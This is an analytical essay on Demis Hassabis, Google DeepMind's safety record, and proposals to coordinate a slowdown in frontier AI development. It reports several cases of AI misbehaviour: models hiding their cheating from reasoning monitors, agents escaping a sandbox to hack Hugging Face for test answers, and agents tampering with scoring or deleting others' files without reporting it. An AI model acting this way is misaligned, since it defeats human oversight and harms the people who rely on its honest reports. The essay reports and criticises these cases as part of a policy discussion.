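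In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Companies there had promised to be open about their models' risks and about how outsiders, such as governments, were involved in testing them. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini 2.5. Google's own evaluations found that the model had not reached any critical capability level, so there is no sign that the late model card hid a dangerous result. But the "experimental" label is a weak excuse, particularly given Hassabis's views on public release, because a company that counts on its users to find faults should tell them what it has already tested.

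By October 2026, two months after Hassabis became chair, Google was publishing far more. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. It covers outside testing for risks involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and has a long chapter on loss of control. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a shorter account for the public, appeared on 13 October.

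Google included at least one unwelcome result for anyone hoping to supervise these systems. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. Google looked at a small training run, not part of any released model, that had put pressure on this written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about cheating in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of its cheating that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

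Cheng also points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make such monitoring less reliable. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for it did not yet exist. Hassabis had told Patel in February 2024 that the field lacked good ways to measure whether a system could deceive people or copy itself out of a lab's control, and he told the hosts in May 2025 that the field still had no agreed safety benchmarks.

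### His forecast about agents

Hassabis told the hosts that things would get "very serious" in two or three years, when agents started to become really capable. He said this would require a step change in research on understanding and controlling AI systems, as well as international agreement on standards.

The first serious incident came in July 2026, sooner than the two to three years Hassabis had estimated in May 2025. A group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Hassabis had the right danger in mind, and had told Patel in 2024 that labs should develop hardened "sandboxes", test environments that would keep an AI in and hackers out.

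There is little evidence of a step change in research. In June 2026 Google DeepMind and its partners announced $10 million in funding for research on the safety of systems with many agents. The funding is welcome but small for a problem that Hassabis had described as very serious.

There is now better evidence on how Google's agents behave. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space, deleted a large file another team was still using, and did not report it.

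| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Of the 20 models, the seven with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. These rates depend on the scenarios that Gray Swan chose, so they don't measure how often an agent cheats in everyday use. They are more useful for comparing models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about twice as often as Anthropic's two models and ten times as often as OpenAI's best.

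The gap between Google's two models is more worrying. Neon's score shows that Google can build an agent that cheats fairly rarely, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often. Hassabis told the hosts in May 2025 that the Flash models were Google's "workhorse" models and among its most popular. If that is still true, many people who use Google's AI may be using the kind of model that did worst.

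## How did he answer questions about the speed of the race?

In the May 2025 interview, Roose asked Hassabis how he felt about the time remaining. The New York Times had reported on a memo that Sergey Brin sent Google's employees earlier that year. As Roose summarized it on Hard Fork, Brin told them that they were in the home stretch and needed to get back to the office and work all the time, because this was when it really mattered. Roose asked whether Hassabis also had the sense of entering a new phase, or an endgame.

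"I think we are past the middle game, that's for sure," said Hassabis, who had played chess for England's junior teams. In chess the endgame follows the middle game, so he was agreeing with Roose in slightly softer words. He added that he had been working every hour there is for 20 years. He thought two, five or even ten years was a short time for a change as big as AGI. He did not say whether everyone else at Google should work those hours too.

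Just before this, the hosts had asked about export controls, the American rules that limit sales of advanced AI chips, chiefly to China. Hassabis was not sure it was a good idea for many places to be able to train frontier models, but he also wanted the world to adopt Western technology. These aims can conflict, because a country that buys American chips in bulk adopts Western technology but also gains the means to train a frontier model. If there were an easy answer, he said, he would be "shouting from the rooftops". He did not say which aim he would give up.

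The hosts then asked whether the United States and China were heading for a conflict over AI. They mentioned the Trump administration's plans to help Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates become AI powers with American chips. Hassabis thought AI was getting caught up in larger geopolitical shifts. He hoped countries would see they were "all in this together" as the systems grew more powerful. He had already said that countries needed shared norms for using AI and shared benchmarks for testing its safety. He hoped "we're on the longer timelines" for the last few steps towards AGI, so there would be time for collaboration, at least among scientists.

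Nobody in that interview asked whether Google would slow down to help create the time. According to the summary of the November 2025 Hard Fork episode, when the hosts asked who was ahead, the answer was again about Google's rate of progress.

### Wanting more time while scaling fast

Hassabis spoke as if he might simply find himself on a given timeline, although the head of a frontier lab has more influence over timelines than almost anyone. Earlier in the May interview, while explaining how AGI might arrive, he had said that Google DeepMind pushes "unbelievably hard on the scaling". If scaling works as he hopes, it will leave less time for the cooperation he wants.

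He made the same two points at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, interviewed him with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis thought "a bit of a slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get this right, but he said it would require some coordination. He had also said that his lab had recovered the intensity of a start-up and was getting used to putting its models into products faster and faster.

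Amodei expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did but said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. Minton Beddoes told him that he could just slow down. Amodei replied that he couldn't, because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He proposed to stop selling them chips, which would leave only the competition between him and Hassabis, something he was "very confident that we can work out". He took a much firmer position on export controls than Hassabis did on Hard Fork.

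At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said. "I think that would be better for the world." She replied that the two of them could do something about it.

That month Hassabis also told the news site Semafor that a shortage of parts was holding the industry back. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he said memory chips were scarce and that he expected something else to run short next. Kim (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis & The Paradox of AI Progress*, quotes him as saying that "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast". A shortage slows all the labs without requiring them to trust each other, but only until suppliers catch up.

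The best defence of Hassabis is that Google would achieve little by holding back alone. He made a commercial version of this argument to Fortune in February 2026: "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will." By that August, Google's models had fallen behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither company waited for it to catch up. This was close to a test of the argument, but Google hadn't fallen behind on purpose, and rivals might respond differently to a lab that chose to stop and invited them to join it.

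The second part of the defence is that a lab at the frontier has more influence over the rules. The evidence for this is weaker. When Hassabis proposed a system for testing AI models in July 2026, rivals and officials took it seriously even though Google's next flagship model was already late. His reputation and Google's size may have counted for more than having the best model.

The main objection is that every lab can give the same excuse. OpenAI can point to Google, Google to Anthropic, and all three to China, so the race continues even if everyone in it would like to go slower. The excuse also gives a lab no point at which to stop, because a lab can use it just as easily two years before AGI as ten years before, when much less is at stake.

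Whether the labs could escape this depends on what their leaders want most. Suppose two labs each choose to slow down or to race, and one of them gives the possible outcomes the following illustrative scores.

| The lab's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if it would rather slow down together than win alone | 3 | 2 |
| Race, if it would rather win alone | 5 | 2 |

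Let *p* be the lab's estimate of the probability that its rival will slow down. Slowing down is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. For a lab that would rather slow down together, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so it should slow down whenever *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and good evidence about what the rival is doing can be enough to get both labs to slow down. For a lab that would rather win alone, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, so racing is better whatever the rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and getting both labs to slow down requires penalties.

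At Davos both men talked as if they were in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if he were sure the other would too. If they meant it, they need a way to check on each other more than they need someone to force them to slow down. But investors, employees and governments also influence what a lab does, and some of them may want to win the race.

### The July 2026 proposal

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a way to coordinate. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that companies and countries were in an "extremely intense" race, and that advances were "outpacing our understanding of the technology". He was confident that people could solve the technical problems if they gave themselves "the time and space", but said they were not currently doing so.

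He wanted the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The stockbrokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's money, because it would need expensive experts and a lot of computing power. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on its board.

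The body would first choose benchmarks and set a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not it was released openly. Its developer would share it with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or trying to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The labs would help write the first tests, but the body would later develop secret ones so that labs could not train their models to pass them.

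Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he hoped the watchdog would be operating before the end of the year. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials. He called the administration's improvised restrictions on Anthropic in June "a bit of a wake-up call". An export-control order had frozen the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure.

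The proposal soon had prominent supporters. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk considered it a good starting point. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Altman and Amodei also had their own plans. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration. Altman wanted an American-led international forum resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency.

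Many critics objected to the model Hassabis had chosen. FINRA gets its money from the firms it regulates, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring them over investors. Kahn gives the example of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that deserved the label. An AI body would be even more at risk of favouring the companies it regulates, because it would oversee only a handful of very rich ones and would need their help to write its first tests.

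Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit AI safety organisation, objected to starting with a voluntary system. He understood the practical reasons for it but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory. In the game above, a voluntary system could work if the labs all prefer to slow down together, but the mandatory stage is needed if even one would rather win alone. Hassabis set no date for that stage.

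Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) had recommended much the same thing two weeks earlier, after AI executives offered G7 leaders a shared system for setting standards. The article recommended accepting the offer if governments and civil society took part and could enforce the standards.

Getting foreign companies to submit is harder. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that the only reason Hassabis gives them to do so is access to the American market, and that China wants a global organisation that the United States does not lead. Kahn notes that a military model would never need access to that market. In the same month, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost matched the best American models, so Chinese labs were now too close behind for the Americans to ignore.

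The July plan would do less to slow the race than it first appears. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab could hand over its model the day before release. (Kahn reports it as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule.) The lab could also keep training its next model during the test, and could already be using the new one internally to speed up its research. Only the provision for a slowdown would affect this, and it is just part of one sentence. Hassabis doesn't say what evidence would trigger a slowdown, who would decide, or how anyone would check that the labs had complied.

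The plan does add an institution, missing at Davos, that could organise the coordination he had said was necessary. Federal oversight might also make an agreement legally safer, since competitors who privately agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law.

### From chief executive to chair

Three weeks later, on 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as head of Google DeepMind. He became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

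Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, and they differ in emphasis. Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work", while Hassabis wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture", a phrase he had used in July for what the whole field needed. Hassabis also told staff that Google had everything it needed to lead, which suggests he was not asking them to slow down.

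Press reports gave a less cheerful background. Google had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised it for June, but *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it had missed three release deadlines. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time out of a feeling that the lab had to catch up, and said that people burn out under constant pressure. The lab had also lost senior researchers, including John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis and left for Anthropic. Google replied that AI was intensely competitive and that people in technology often change jobs.

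Three engineers blamed these delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding, and none of the reasons Nolan reports concerns safety, so the delays are not evidence of caution. The long hours are closer to what Brin had asked for in his memo, and this engineer said they were wearing people out without putting Google back in the lead.

Outsiders disagreed about how much the change mattered. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that many saw it as a judgment on Google's position, partly because Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, announced his departure the same day. Google said the two moves were unrelated. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change mattered little because Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day.

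If Peers is right, Hassabis had less control over the lab's pace than his title suggested, even before August. He certainly had less control afterwards. He gained time to argue for a coordinated slowdown, but he would now have to persuade Kavukcuoglu and Pichai before Google could join one.

### The slowdown debate

By then the idea had support inside the labs. In late July more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it.

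Amodei went further on 12 September and called on AI companies to slow down. A few days earlier Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei wanted frontier labs to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, with offices, badges and company laptops. He also wanted democratic governments to help the labs coordinate, and then to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to having such evaluators. Altman supported a slower pace, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

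The evaluators address the assurance problem. If outsiders work inside each lab and can report what they find, a rival has better reason to believe the lab has slowed down.

In a Financial Times interview relayed by 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), Shane Legg said that Amodei's idea of slowing the release of frontier models without halting research was worth considering, but that people needed to discuss how it would work. He also said that the industry must not let AI's abilities get ahead of its safety measures. James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said that the only race Google wanted to be in was the one to get the technology right.

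Legg, Manyika and Hassabis had just launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI, including the July proposal. In another of its essays, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind warned that competition could weaken companies' incentive to keep their models' reasoning readable. They argued for making the race safer rather than slower, because they thought regulation could help and that labs could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

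Hassabis returned to the subject at an AI summit in Dublin on 14 October. He called that year's hacks by AI agents "early warning shots" and said bigger ones could come within a year or two if security did not catch up, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he also said governments had to balance regulating AI with seizing its opportunities. This is compatible with his July plan, which would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fell below the frontier.

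He has wanted more time since at least May 2025, and has thought since at least January 2026 that the labs would have to take it together. He can consistently compete hard while asking for a rule that would bind everyone, just as a company can use a tax break while campaigning to abolish it. He also became more specific, first expressing a hope, then stating a condition, and then proposing an institution. Meanwhile, his estimate of the time left shrank from five to ten years at Davos to "only a few short years" in the July essay.

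Hassabis has asked for coordination without saying what Google would do as its part, and this is the weak point in his position. He could have pressed Google to promise to hold back its largest training runs if named rivals did the same and let inspectors in. Google would lose little by making this promise if the rivals refused, and it would give them a reason to believe that Google would rather slow down together than win alone. He was in a stronger position to secure such a promise before August 2026, when he still ran the lab.
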